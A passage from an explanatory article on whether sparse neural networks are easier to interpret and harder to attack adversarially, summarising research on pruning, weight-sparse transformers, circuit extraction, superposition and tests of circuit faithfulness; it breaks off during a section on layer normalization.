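# Sparse neural networks: whether pruning makes models easier to explain and harder to attack

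## What sparsity, explanation and adversarial attack mean

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies the signal passing along it. A neuron adds up the weighted signals it receives and sends on a result, its activation. In an ordinary, dense network, nearly every weight is nonzero. In a sparse network, most weights are exactly zero, so most of the connections are effectively absent. Engineers make networks sparse mainly to save memory and computing time. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021), a survey of more than 300 papers, estimates that models can be made 10 to 100 times smaller without significant loss of accuracy.

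Some researchers hope that a network with few connections might also be easier to explain, so that someone auditing it for faults could follow what it computes, and harder to fool with inputs that an attacker has altered. The hope for easier explanation goes back to the late 1980s, when researchers found that sparse versions of networks with tens to hundreds of parameters were easier to interpret. Hoefler and colleagues left open whether this carries over to models with millions or billions of parameters. They also listed seven papers that found sparsity can improve robustness to attacks.

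### Kinds of sparsity

Weight sparsity is the share of a network's weights that are exactly zero. In a model with 99% weight sparsity, one weight in a hundred is nonzero, and the same weights are zero for every input. Activation sparsity is the share of internal signals that are zero on a given input, so the pattern changes from one input to the next. Even dense networks have some activation sparsity, because a common component called a ReLU turns every negative signal into zero.

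A network can be much sparser in its activations than in its weights, or the reverse. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model on children's stories. Its weights are dense, but only the 8 most active of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main processing block can pass on a signal at any one time. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a project at OpenAI, trained language models in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Their training also limited activations to about one nonzero in four.

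Mixture-of-experts models cause the most confusion about the word "sparse". Such a model groups its neurons into blocks, called "experts", and uses only a few of them on each input. People often call these models sparse for that reason, but almost all of their stored weights are nonzero, so Gao and colleagues class them as weight-dense. Findings about weight-sparse models may therefore not apply to them.

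### How a network becomes sparse

Pruning means removing weights or whole units from a network. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) describes the task as a search for a mask, a list of zeros and ones that marks which of the network's $p$ weights to keep. For a target sparsity $s$, the mask may keep at most $p(1-s)$ weights, and the best mask gives the network the smallest error. Nobody can search all the masks, because even a network of 100 weights has about $10^{29}$ ways to lose half of them. Every practical method therefore uses a shortcut to guess which weights matter.

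Methods also differ in when they prune:

- **After training.** This is the most common schedule. Engineers train a dense model fully, remove part of it and usually follow with recovery finetuning, a further spell of training in which the removed weights stay at zero. The surviving weights took their values alongside the ones now gone, and there is no reason why those values should still be the best.
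- **During training.** Gao and colleagues zero all but the largest weights in each weight matrix after every training step, and tighten the limit gradually from fully dense to the target. This is weight-sparse training.
- **Before training.** Some methods score the random starting weights and discard the least promising. Others search for a good subnetwork by training and pruning a trial copy, then reset the survivors and train them in earnest.

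Unstructured pruning removes individual weights, leaving zeros scattered through the network. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, filters (the pattern detectors of an image network), attention heads or layers. It leaves a smaller network that may itself be dense, so a pruned network is not necessarily sparse. N:M sparsity is a compromise that allows at most N nonzero weights in each group of M neighbouring weights. Some Nvidia chips can speed up networks with the 2:4 pattern, which allows at most two nonzero weights in every four.

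The heuristic for choosing which weights to remove matters a good deal. Suppose we must remove one of a neuron's two incoming connections. The first has weight 0.1 and carries signals of typical size 10. The second has weight 0.5 and carries signals of typical size 1. Magnitude pruning removes the weight with the smallest absolute value, here 0.1. But that connection contributes 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the neuron's sum, while the other contributes only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Wanda, a pruning method that uses these products as its scores and therefore removes the 0.5 weight.

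Such cases are common in large language models, because a few of their internal signals are about 100 times larger than the rest. Wanda estimates signal sizes from a small sample of text and compares only weights that feed the same neuron. When Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model without any finetuning, average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 46.9% with magnitude pruning and to 54.2% with Wanda. Two models with the same sparsity can therefore have quite different connections left, and neither score measures how easy the pruned model is to understand or to attack.

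### Levels of explanation

"Easier to explain" is vague unless we specify which part of the model is being explained. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) sorts methods for looking inside networks by whether they explain weights, neurons, subnetworks or the patterns of activation across a layer.

The smallest part of a model to explain is a single weight. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, switch off one weight, find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then test the rule on new text. A weight passes if restoring it only where the rule applies undoes at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only elsewhere undoes no more than 25%. About 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse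 models passed reliably, against 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short description.

Ideally, we could find one concept that a neuron responds to, but often there are several. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as polysemantic if it responds strongly to unrelated concepts and changing its activation affects the model's behaviour on each of them.

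Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a way around this problem. An SAE is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. These features are often easier to name than neurons, but they may be products of the SAE rather than units the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues checked this with a model whose true components are known. The average match between the direction of a true component and that of the nearest SAE feature was 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match.

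A circuit is a small set of nodes and connections that suffices to reproduce one behaviour. Researchers look for circuits by ablation, which means switching off parts of the model to see which ones the behaviour depends on. They do this by setting the parts' signals to zero or to their average. Studies define a node differently. Gao and colleagues define it as a neuron, an attention channel, or a single point where a layer reads from or writes to the model's shared internal signal, while Korznikov and colleagues define it as a neuron in a layer's main processing block. Circuits with the same number of nodes in these two studies are therefore not the same size.

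Attribution maps score each part of the input, such as each pixel, by how much it influenced the output. A map can show that a classifier relied on the background of a photo, but not how the classifier processed that background internally. Barez and colleagues also point to evidence that some mapping methods are insensitive to the model's parameters. This casts doubt on their faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computes.

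A model can look simpler at one of these levels and no simpler at another. Unstructured pruning deletes connections but leaves the neurons in place, so paths through the network become easier to trace, while a surviving neuron may still respond to the same mix of concepts. Räuker and colleagues concluded from the studies they reviewed that sparsity simplifies the analysis of subnetworks but may not make individual neurons clearer. The activation-sparse model of Korznikov and colleagues has neurons that are easier to describe, even though its weights are not sparse. Automatically written descriptions predicted when its neurons would fire with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for an equally capable dense model and 50% for guessing. The finding that weight-sparse language models have smaller circuits is therefore compatible with the finding that pruned vision transformers are no simpler inside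 than their originals.

### Superposition and two rival intuitions

The leading explanation for why a neuron responds to unrelated concepts is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by training tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions. When all five features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

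Superposition causes interference between features. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so switching on one feature looks like switching on each neighbour at about 31% strength (the cosine of 72 degrees). If features seldom occur together, a network can filter out most of this noise. More dimensions allow more features for the same interference, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially. "Sparse" has yet another meaning here, which is that a feature rarely occurs in the data, and sparser features lead to *more* superposition.

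Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks are noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones. If so, forcing a model to be sparse might reveal the network it simulates. Gao and colleagues reason that a neuron that can read from and write to only a few places has little ability to spread a concept across many. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) state a version of this idea for pruning, that unnecessary parameters merely obscure a simpler function.

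They also state the opposite hypothesis, that a large network has room to represent many concepts recognisably but must compress them as it loses parameters, which makes them harder to find. Their remaining hypothesis is that pruning makes no difference until accuracy suffers. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) supports the idea of compression in general terms, because training a fixed architecture on several unrelated tasks squeezes more functions into it and makes its neurons more polysemantic. Korznikov and colleagues observed something similar directly when they trained a narrower dense layer to imitate one of their wide, activation-sparse layers. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the original neurons.

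The two intuitions conflict less than they seem to, because a different quantity is held fixed in each. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) spread the same number of nonzero weights over more neurons. In one task, a network had to detect whether all four switches were on in any of eight groups. With eight neurons, it reached 78.7% accuracy. With sixteen neurons and no extra weights, it reached 88.7% when the connections were divided among the neurons at random, and 99.4% when they were divided according to the groups.

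Two groups interfere with each other when all eight of their switches feed the same neuron. Halving each neuron's connections makes this about $2^8 = 256$ times less likely for any one neuron. But there are twice as many neurons, so the expected number of collisions falls by a factor of about 128.

The untangling here comes from combining few connections per neuron with plenty of neurons. Gao and colleagues likewise widen their models while holding the number of nonzero weights constant. Pruning a finished model adds no neurons, and structured pruning removes some, so pruned models seem more likely to pack features together than to untangle them. This reasoning assumes that superposition is the main cause of polysemantic neurons. Barez and colleagues caution that this is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons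 for every feature.

### Adversarial examples and how researchers measure robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a model get it wrong. The perturbation budget is the limit on the change. A common budget for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos in ten classes, is 8/255, which means the attacker may shift each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs that an attacker may change within the budget.

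Researchers cannot try every permitted change to an input, so they run an attack and count how many inputs the model still gets right. A weak attack therefore makes a model look more robust than it is. The standard single attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most increases the model's error and pulls it back whenever it exceeds the permitted limit. Poor settings, such as a badly chosen number of steps, can make PGD fail against a vulnerable model. Piras and colleagues describe AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and needs no manual tuning, as the current reference method.

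The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples made during training. Formally, it looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i).$$

The inner part, usually solved with PGD, finds the change $\delta_i$ to input $x_i$ that increases the error $\mathcal{L}$ the most within the budget $\epsilon$. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that error on the altered input, whose correct label is $y_i$.

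The two-weight neuron gives one reason to expect sparsity to make a network harder to attack. If an attacker can shift each input by up to $\epsilon$, the neuron's sum can move by as much as 0.6$\epsilon$. Without the 0.5 weight, it can move by only 0.1$\epsilon$. Pruning has cut the neuron's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input, from 0.6 to 0.1. In a deep network, pruning need not lower this constant, because two paths may cancel each other out, and deleting one leaves the other's effect uncancelled. Pruning may also shrink the margin by which the right answer beats the wrong ones, so that a smaller change to the input is enough to cause an error.

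Piras and colleagues give another reason to doubt that pruning makes models harder to attack. A robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary between classes, which is harder to maintain with fewer parameters. However, Elhage and colleagues found preliminary evidence that superposition is linked to adversarial examples. If the link holds up, a network with less superposition might be both easier to explain and harder to attack.

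### Pruning a finished model and training a sparse one

A pruned model and a model trained under a limit on nonzero weights can have the same number of zeros but get them in very different ways. The pruned model first learns its task with all its connections available, and pruning then removes some of them. Recovery finetuning usually adjusts the remaining weights only a little, so the model has limited room to reorganize. In weight-sparse training, the model has to learn its task with few connections from early on.

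Pruning can also damage a mechanism without the usual tests showing it. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes cases in which structured pruning silences or inverts a circuit. Perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, may rank a model with an inverted circuit as less damaged than one with a silenced circuit. Checking that the circuit's parts are still present can wrongly suggest that the circuit is intact.

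Weight-sparse training avoids removing weights from a trained model, but it means building a new one, and Gao and colleagues call their models extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. Some studies fall between the two approaches. Frankle and Bau pruned a trained image classifier in rounds, and after each round reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training. The network then retrained almost from the start, so it could reorganise far more than ordinary finetuning would have allowed.

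## Language models trained with few connections

The strongest evidence that sparsity can make a language model easier to explain comes from the weight-sparse models that Gao and colleagues trained at OpenAI. For a few simple behaviours, these models, which had to learn with very few connections, developed circuits small enough for a person to trace down to the individual weight. The experiments also showed that someone who understands a circuit can use that knowledge to fool the model.

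### Training under a limit on nonzero weights

The models are transformers, the standard design for language models, and closely resemble OpenAI's older GPT-2. They read text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word or a bracket, and predict the next one. In most of the models, 2,048 numbers, called residual channels, represent each token as it passes through eight layers. Each layer computes something from these channels and adds the result back to them. It does this in two blocks: an attention block, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP block, which contains neurons that process each token separately.

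The training data was 35 billion tokens of Python code written by versions of GPT-4. About 10 billion of these tokens were deliberately simple and repetitive. Gao and colleagues hoped this would make interesting circuits visible in small models, but they did not test whether it helped.

The program zeroes some weights after each training step, but the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) still updates the zeroed weights at the next step. A zeroed weight returns if that update makes it larger than one of the weights that were kept. The network can therefore keep changing which connections it uses as it learns, which ordinary recovery finetuning does not allow.

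The limit on nonzero weights tightens steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. It applies to every weight matrix, including those that translate tokens into channels, so the researchers can make a model wider without adding nonzero weights.

The experiment does not fully isolate weight sparsity, because the training also limits activations. Gao and colleagues found that this mild activation sparsity helps, but too much hurts. They also gave the models a dense table of how often one token follows another. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, more than the number of nonzero weights in the sparsest models. Each entry is easy to understand, and the network does not have to memorise common pairs. However, some of the model's skill therefore lies outside the sparse network.

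### Finding the circuit for a task

Even the sparsest models have about 900,000 nonzero weights, too many to read one by one. Gao and colleagues therefore wrote 20 tasks in which a model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code, and looked for the circuit that performs each task. One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and the two versions of each prompt differ only in the mark that opened the string. Another task is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two.

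The search works by switching nodes off. Each node $i$ gets an adjustable number $\tau_i$ between −1 and 1. If the number is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise its activation $x_i$ stays fixed at $\bar{x}_i$, its average over the training text:

$$x_i \mapsto \begin{cases} x_i & \text{if } \tau_i > 0 \\ \bar{x}_i & \text{if } \tau_i \le 0. \end{cases}$$

This is called mean ablation. The same nodes are on or off for every prompt and every token, so the result is a circuit for the whole task. The search then looks for the switches that minimise

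$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda k,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the error on the task, $k$ is the number of nodes left on, and $\lambda$ sets the price of keeping a node. An on-off switch gives the optimizer no slope to follow, so the researchers use the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve in its place.

Finally, they adjust $k$ until the circuit just reaches a task loss of 0.15. This roughly means giving the right answer a probability of 86%, because $e^{-0.15} \approx 0.86$. Guessing between two answers would give a loss of about 0.69. The search is sensitive to its settings, so they run it 256 times for every combination of model and task. Even then, it may miss a smaller circuit.

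The size of a circuit is the number of its edges, which are nonzero weights connecting two nodes. For example, one neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges. Gao and colleagues average the sizes across tasks with a geometric mean, which stops one very large circuit from dominating the average.

### Smaller circuits at the same capability

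The researchers' main comparison is between one sparse and one dense model with the same pretraining loss, so the two predict code from the training distribution equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller, whether the researchers looked for rough circuits or very accurate ones.

Part of the gap comes from counting edges. In a dense model, almost every pair of nodes that could be connected is connected, so the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. A dense circuit with four times as many nodes would have about 16 times as many edges. Counting edges is still reasonable, because anyone who reads a circuit has to follow them, but the result does not mean that the sparse model uses a sixteenth as many concepts.

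A small circuit that can do the task might not be the part the model uses. Gao and colleagues therefore also ablated the circuit's few nodes and left the rest of the model intact. Performance on the tasks collapsed, which suggests that the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) casts doubt on how much these tests establish, presenting evidence that the extracted circuits can misrepresent the model's true computations.

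The researchers then varied the number of nonzero weights from 0.9 million to 14.8 million and the total number of weights from roughly ten million to a billion. If the total stays fixed, fewer nonzero weights mean smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes circuits smaller and predictions better. A wider model has fewer connections per neuron but more possible places for them. Specifying which $L_0$ of $N$ weights are nonzero takes about $L_0 \log N$ bits, so a larger $N$ lets the model store more information in its wiring.

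Longer training improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger. So a sparse model can become both more capable and harder to explain without any change in its sparsity.

### Closing a string

Circuit size is only an indirect measure of whether people can understand a circuit. To test understanding directly, Gao and colleagues worked through three circuits by hand, taking about one researcher-day for each. They chose circuits that looked simple and manually removed some leftover nodes. Average circuits in the scaling experiments had hundreds or thousands of edges, so these three are much simpler than most.

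The simplest one closes strings. Suppose that the text so far is `print("Circuit sparsity`. The model must remember that the string opened with a double quotation mark and close it with the same kind. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, describes the circuit in four steps:

1. **Encode the mark.** One residual channel carries a signal for an opening double mark, and another for an opening single mark.
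2. **Separate "where" from "which".** Two neurons in the first layer, one for each kind of mark, write to two new channels. The first channel is positive after either mark, so it shows where the string began. The second is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one, so it shows which kind it was.
3. **Fetch the answer.** An attention head in a later layer carries this information to the end of the string.
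4. **Predict.** The model outputs the closing mark that matches the sign of the fetched signal.

In the third step, an attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token. Tokens that match better get more attention, and the head adds up the tokens' values in proportion to the attention each gets. Here the "where" channel supplies the key and the "which" channel supplies the value, so the opening mark gets nearly all the attention and the head copies the mark's kind to the current token.

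The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two edges lead into the neurons, four lead from the neurons to the two new channels, two lead into the attention head and one leads out of it. The query has no edge because it is effectively constant. Gao and colleagues checked this by fixing the query at one value on all the training text, which did less than a fifth of the damage of setting it to zero.

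The channel that receives the head's output seems to do the same job outside the 20 tasks. Across the training text, it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero elsewhere. But the researchers picked it as a particularly clean example, and some of the circuit's other nodes have more mixed meanings. This circuit uses only 9 of the 41 edges that the two neurons and two attention channels have in total.

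### Tracking a variable's type

Another task requires the model to track a variable's type. A program sets `current` to either an empty set or an empty string. Much later, when `current` appears again, the model has to predict `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string, although the name alone doesn't show which type it is.

Gao and colleagues believe the model solves this with two attention heads. Where the program creates the object, the first head copies the variable's name onto the token that shows the type. When the name appears again, the second head finds the earlier token with that name attached and copies the type from it.

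The explanation covers seven attention channels with 100 edges to the rest of the network. It is much less complete than the one for string closing, because the researchers give only a rough outline and do not account for every edge. OpenAI acknowledges that circuits for more complicated behaviours are harder to explain fully, but says people can use even partial explanations to predict what the model will do.

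### Counting brackets and predicting failures

The third circuit determines how the model closes a list in Python. A flat list such as `[5, 3]` ends with one bracket, while a row at the end of a nested list such as `[[5, 3]]` needs two. The model uses a cruder method than counting the open brackets and subtracting the closed ones, which would be a natural approach.

An attention channel in an early layer responds to each open bracket. The channel's head has a query of zero, so every earlier token gets the same share of attention. The head therefore averages the bracket signal over all the text so far, and the result is proportional to $b/n$ for $b$ open brackets among $n$ tokens. A later head signals "nested list" if this average exceeds a threshold.

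So the model uses the density of open brackets to estimate nesting depth. This usually works on short, ordinary prompts. Gao and colleagues tried two ways to make it fail, both based on the formula.

The first was to increase $b$ by putting a comment with a stray open bracket above a flat list. Python ignores comments, so the correct answer was still one closing bracket, but the model predicted two.

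The second is to increase $n$. For example, a flat list with one open bracket in 10 tokens has a density of 0.1, while a nested list with two in 40 tokens has a density of only 0.05, so the nested list looks flatter by this measure. The researchers lengthened nested lists and found that the model did start to close them with one bracket where it needed two. Its errors closely followed the fall in the value of the channel that stores the average.

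Both attacks worked on the full model, not just on the extracted circuit. This is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's ability to do the task, because the explanation predicted mistakes that the researchers had not used to find it. To get such a simple diagram, though, the researchers left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that seemed to repeat or amplify the main signal, and rescaled two nodes to compensate.

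The attack with long lists also worked on dense models of similar capability. A flaw found by reading a sparse model may therefore also exist in ordinary models, where it would be much harder to find. But Gao and colleagues did not trace the dense models' circuits, so we do not know whether those models also average over brackets or fail on long lists for another reason. Sparse and dense models tend to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starting points, but models can make similar errors for different reasons.

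This is the most direct link between explanation and security in research on sparse networks. An ordinary attack such as PGD searches for a harmful change automatically and doesn't necessarily show why the change works. Here, a person studied the mechanism and worked out what would break it. The same knowledge could help a developer write better tests or repair the model, or help an attacker write a malicious input.

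The experiment shows that a readable model can still be easy to fool, but it does not show whether sparse models are generally more or less robust than dense ones. The researchers did not measure robust accuracy or limit how much an attacker could change the input, and adding dozens of items to a list is a large change. The long-list attack also worked on dense models, which suggests only that sparsity did not create this particular weakness.

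### Testing weights one at a time

Researchers chose the task for each of the three circuits in advance. Someone auditing a model may not know which tasks to look for, and a weight that does one job on the test prompts may do another elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided this problem by testing single weights on general text, using the automatically written rules described earlier. In a sparse model of Python code from November 2025 and a smaller sparse model trained on simple stories, between 12% and 31% of the nonzero weights each had one short description that identified when the weight mattered.

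In a single check on new text, a few percent of the weights in the two dense models passed, but most of these seem to have passed by luck. A rule that picks places in the text at random can score up to 0.5, and the pass mark is 0.75. Because the method tries about 100 rules per weight and keeps the best, some weights will pass by chance. To measure this, the researchers scored every weight again on ten separate samples of text. Stable differences between weights accounted for 85% to 90% of the variation in scores in the sparse models, compared with 47% in Pythia-70m, a small dense model. When only the weights that pass reliably are counted, the totals fall for all the models, but the relative gap between sparse and dense models widens.

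The exact percentages are less certain than the ranking. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the study's version for the machine-learning conference ICML, gives 17% to 35% for the sparse models and 5% to 9% for the dense ones. Changing which language model writes the rules can also shift the rate by up to 30 percentage points, though the sparse models had higher rates than the dense ones with every rule-writer the researchers tried. Only one of the dense models shares its architecture and training text with a sparse one, so the comparison with Pythia-70m reflects other differences as well as sparsity.

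A neuron's weights can reveal structure that its overall label leaves out. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, and the rules for its nine nonzero input weights distinguish between numbers with one, two and three digits. In the story model, a neuron that seems to detect speech verbs gets positive input from "said" and "whispered" and negative input from "thought" and "believed", with the negative weights helping it distinguish speaking from thinking.

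The method can also miss weights with a clear purpose. One weight in the string-closing circuit reduces the chance of a closing mark while the model is still inside a string. The best rule based only on the current token scored −0.98, because the same mark can open or close a string. When rules could also use the previous eight tokens, the best score rose to 0.83. More flexible rules might therefore explain more weights. But even a complete set of rules would not fully explain the model, because a good rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

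Other researchers can now inspect the same networks with public tools. OpenAI has released the weights behind the bracket and variable circuits as *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced a visualizer with automatic labels for neurons and channels. Standard labelling tools produced vague labels such as "snippets of code", so they wrote a new tool for Python. They also had to label positive and negative activations separately. One neuron is strongly positive on the keyword `for` and strongly negative on the function `sorted`, so a single label would describe only half its behaviour. They warn that the tool still needs full validation.

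### Limiting signals instead of weights

The weight-sparse models also have sparse activations, so a test of activation sparsity alone is useful. Korznikov and colleagues tested it in a language model of children's stories, whose neurons are easier to describe than those of an equally capable dense model.

Most of the improvement comes from limiting the activations. The sparse model is also wider than that dense model, but a dense model of the same width as the sparse one scored 67% on the test of neuron descriptions, compared with 87% for the sparse model.

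Its circuits are small too. Given a story about a hungry boy that stops after the words "something to", the model predicts "eat" with 98% probability. When Korznikov and colleagues switched off all but 11 neurons, the model kept 95% of that probability. Removing only those 11 cut the probability to a fifth. One of the neurons responds to hunger, and strongly reversing its signal made "eat" less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. They repeated the search on 15 more prompts. In 14 of them, at most 50 neurons were enough, and the median was 12.

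These circuits are narrower than the ones for Python code and define a node differently. Each explains one prediction on one prompt, while Gao and colleagues look for one circuit that works on every prompt in a task. The neurons here also have dense connections. We can learn which concepts the model used from a list of 12 clearly labeled neurons without seeing every step by which it combined them.

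Limiting activations seems to cost less capability than one might expect. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and limits, and found that the prediction error $\mathcal{L}$ roughly follows

$$\mathcal{L} = 1.696 \cdot M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is the width of the MLP block relative to the number of residual channels and $K$ is the number of neurons that may be active. According to this formula, cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times the width to keep the error the same. The cost is higher if we start from a model with no limit. The main sparse model has eight times as many neurons per block as the dense model that matches its error.

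These results all come from models with five layers and 256 residual channels, trained on very simple stories. Their neurons represent things like loud noises, planning verbs and the moral at the end of a story. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that these models are too small for abstract reasoning or world knowledge, so the results do not show whether neurons for these would be equally clear.

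### Cost and scale

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar capability. One reason is that modern chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits specialised for such blocks can do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Zeros scattered irregularly through a matrix break up the blocks, so the program must either multiply many zeros or use the slower part of the chip.

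Training also takes extra memory, because the optimizer keeps information about every weight, including those at zero, which might become nonzero again. Many neurons stop activating during training, so part of the model's width goes unused. Gao and colleagues think better software and training methods could considerably narrow the efficiency gap with dense models. They do not expect the gap to close, because even a chip designed for irregular connections would need extra space for wiring.

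In the more complex circuits of sparse models, concepts are still spread over several nodes, and those nodes also do other jobs, although less so than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that much wider models might fix this. They also raise the possibility that a little superposition is useful to a model, in which case training would keep producing it.

Even a node with one clear meaning may not be an on-off signal. The bracket circuit, for instance, has a node with three levels, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. To see how common this is, the researchers replaced the nodes in their circuits with two-level switches and measured how much performance fell. Adding nonzero weights to a model of fixed size generally made the drop smaller, so the sparsest models were not the easiest to explain by this measure, even though their circuits were smaller.

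The largest uncertainty is whether these models can be scaled up and remain interpretable. Gao and colleagues reported at ICML in 2026 that they had not found a way to do this beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still listed it as a problem in November 2026. More capable models might need circuits so large that only automated tools could make sense of them, and some of their abilities might have no simple description.

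For these reasons, Gao and colleagues do not propose to train the most capable systems this way. They have begun to connect sparse models to existing dense ones, but they mainly hope to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and learn general principles from it. They are still a long way from that goal, and OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of even the current small models remain unexplained.

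## Tests of whether the extracted circuits are faithful

A small circuit explains a model only if the model does the task in the same way as the circuit. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (February 2026), Jacob Drori tested this by repeating the main OpenAI experiment on new tasks. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense model, but some of the circuits worked differently from the models they came from.

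### The replication

Drori trained four language models, each with two layers, on simple stories. One is dense, and the others keep one weight in 64, one in 200 and one in 500. A search much like the original one then looked for circuits for three tasks:

- complete "when mia was at the park," with "she", or with "he" after a male name
- complete "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him", so that the pronoun matches the first name
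- end a short sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

Gao and colleagues measured circuit size by counting edges, which favors sparse models. For example, ten neurons that each read from the same ten channels have 100 edges, while ten that each read from only two of those channels have 20, although both circuits have 20 nodes. Drori counted nodes instead, so a smaller circuit by that measure involves fewer parts of the model.

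On the two pronoun tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the question-mark task, only two did, and the difference was smaller. The comparison is rough because the models have from 0.5 million to 1.4 million nonzero weights. Still, it suggests that the original finding was not just a result of counting edges.

The replication changed one important detail. The original search fixes each removed node at its average activation, while Drori's sets it to zero, because this usually gave smaller circuits. (A commenter on the post had generally found the opposite.)

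### Signs of unfaithfulness

Drori invented a nonsense task to test whether the search could find a circuit for something the model doesn't do. The right continuation was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". Training on ordinary stories should not teach a model this rule. Even so, the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the right word a probability of about 95%. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar score, which is somewhat reassuring, but 30 is still very few.

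The search can find circuits that give the right answers without reflecting how the full model works, because it has so many to choose from and rewards only correct answers. A model with 10,000 nodes has about $10^{87}$ possible circuits of 30 nodes. Earlier vision studies similarly found that a well-chosen part of a network with random weights can perform well. One commenter replied that if you sort through enough scrap metal, you will eventually find a piece that works as a screw, but you can still learn what a real screw is for by looking at it. That's fair, but we can't determine from a good task score whether the model uses the circuit or the search found one that happens to work.

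One of the circuits for the real pronoun task lacks a step that the model uses. In the full model, an attention head at the end of the sentence attends strongly to the name. The circuit has none of the query or key nodes that produce this pattern, so there the head spreads its attention evenly over the whole text. The circuit still gets the right answer because its value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Someone who studied only the circuit would not learn that the full model uses attention to pick out the name.

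Nodes can also change their meaning in the circuit, because a node's activation depends on the nodes that feed it, which the search may have removed. One node in a question-mark circuit is negative on questions and close to zero on other sentences. In the full model, the same node's value at the end of a sentence does not show whether the sentence is a question. In another circuit, a node tracks the gender of the first name, but it does not do so in the full model. A third node changes less. It is positive on male names in the full model and negative on female names in the circuit, so it still helps to tell them apart.

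The worst problem for someone auditing a model is that a circuit can give wrong predictions about new inputs. For the task with two names, Drori ran the search only on prompts in which the names had different genders. On these prompts, you can get the right pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The two rules disagree when both names have the same gender. For example, after "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", where both names are male, the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her".

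The full model gave the right pronoun a mean probability of 0.89 when the two names differed in gender and 0.81 when they had the same gender, so it cannot rely mainly on the second name. But when Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starting points, many of the 77 runs that met the loss target produced circuits that almost always failed on same-gender prompts. An auditor who got one of these circuits would expect the model to fail on same-gender prompts, which it usually gets right.

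The full model might use a little of both rules, which would explain why it does slightly worse when the genders match. In that case, the search sometimes picked out a real but minor part of the model and left out the main one.

### How normalization makes small circuits look sufficient

Part of the problem comes from layer normalization, a step that rescales a model's internal signals to a standard size. Just before the final prediction, a common version divides the value $x_i$ in each of the $n$ channels by the root mean square of them all:

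$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} x_j^2}}.$$

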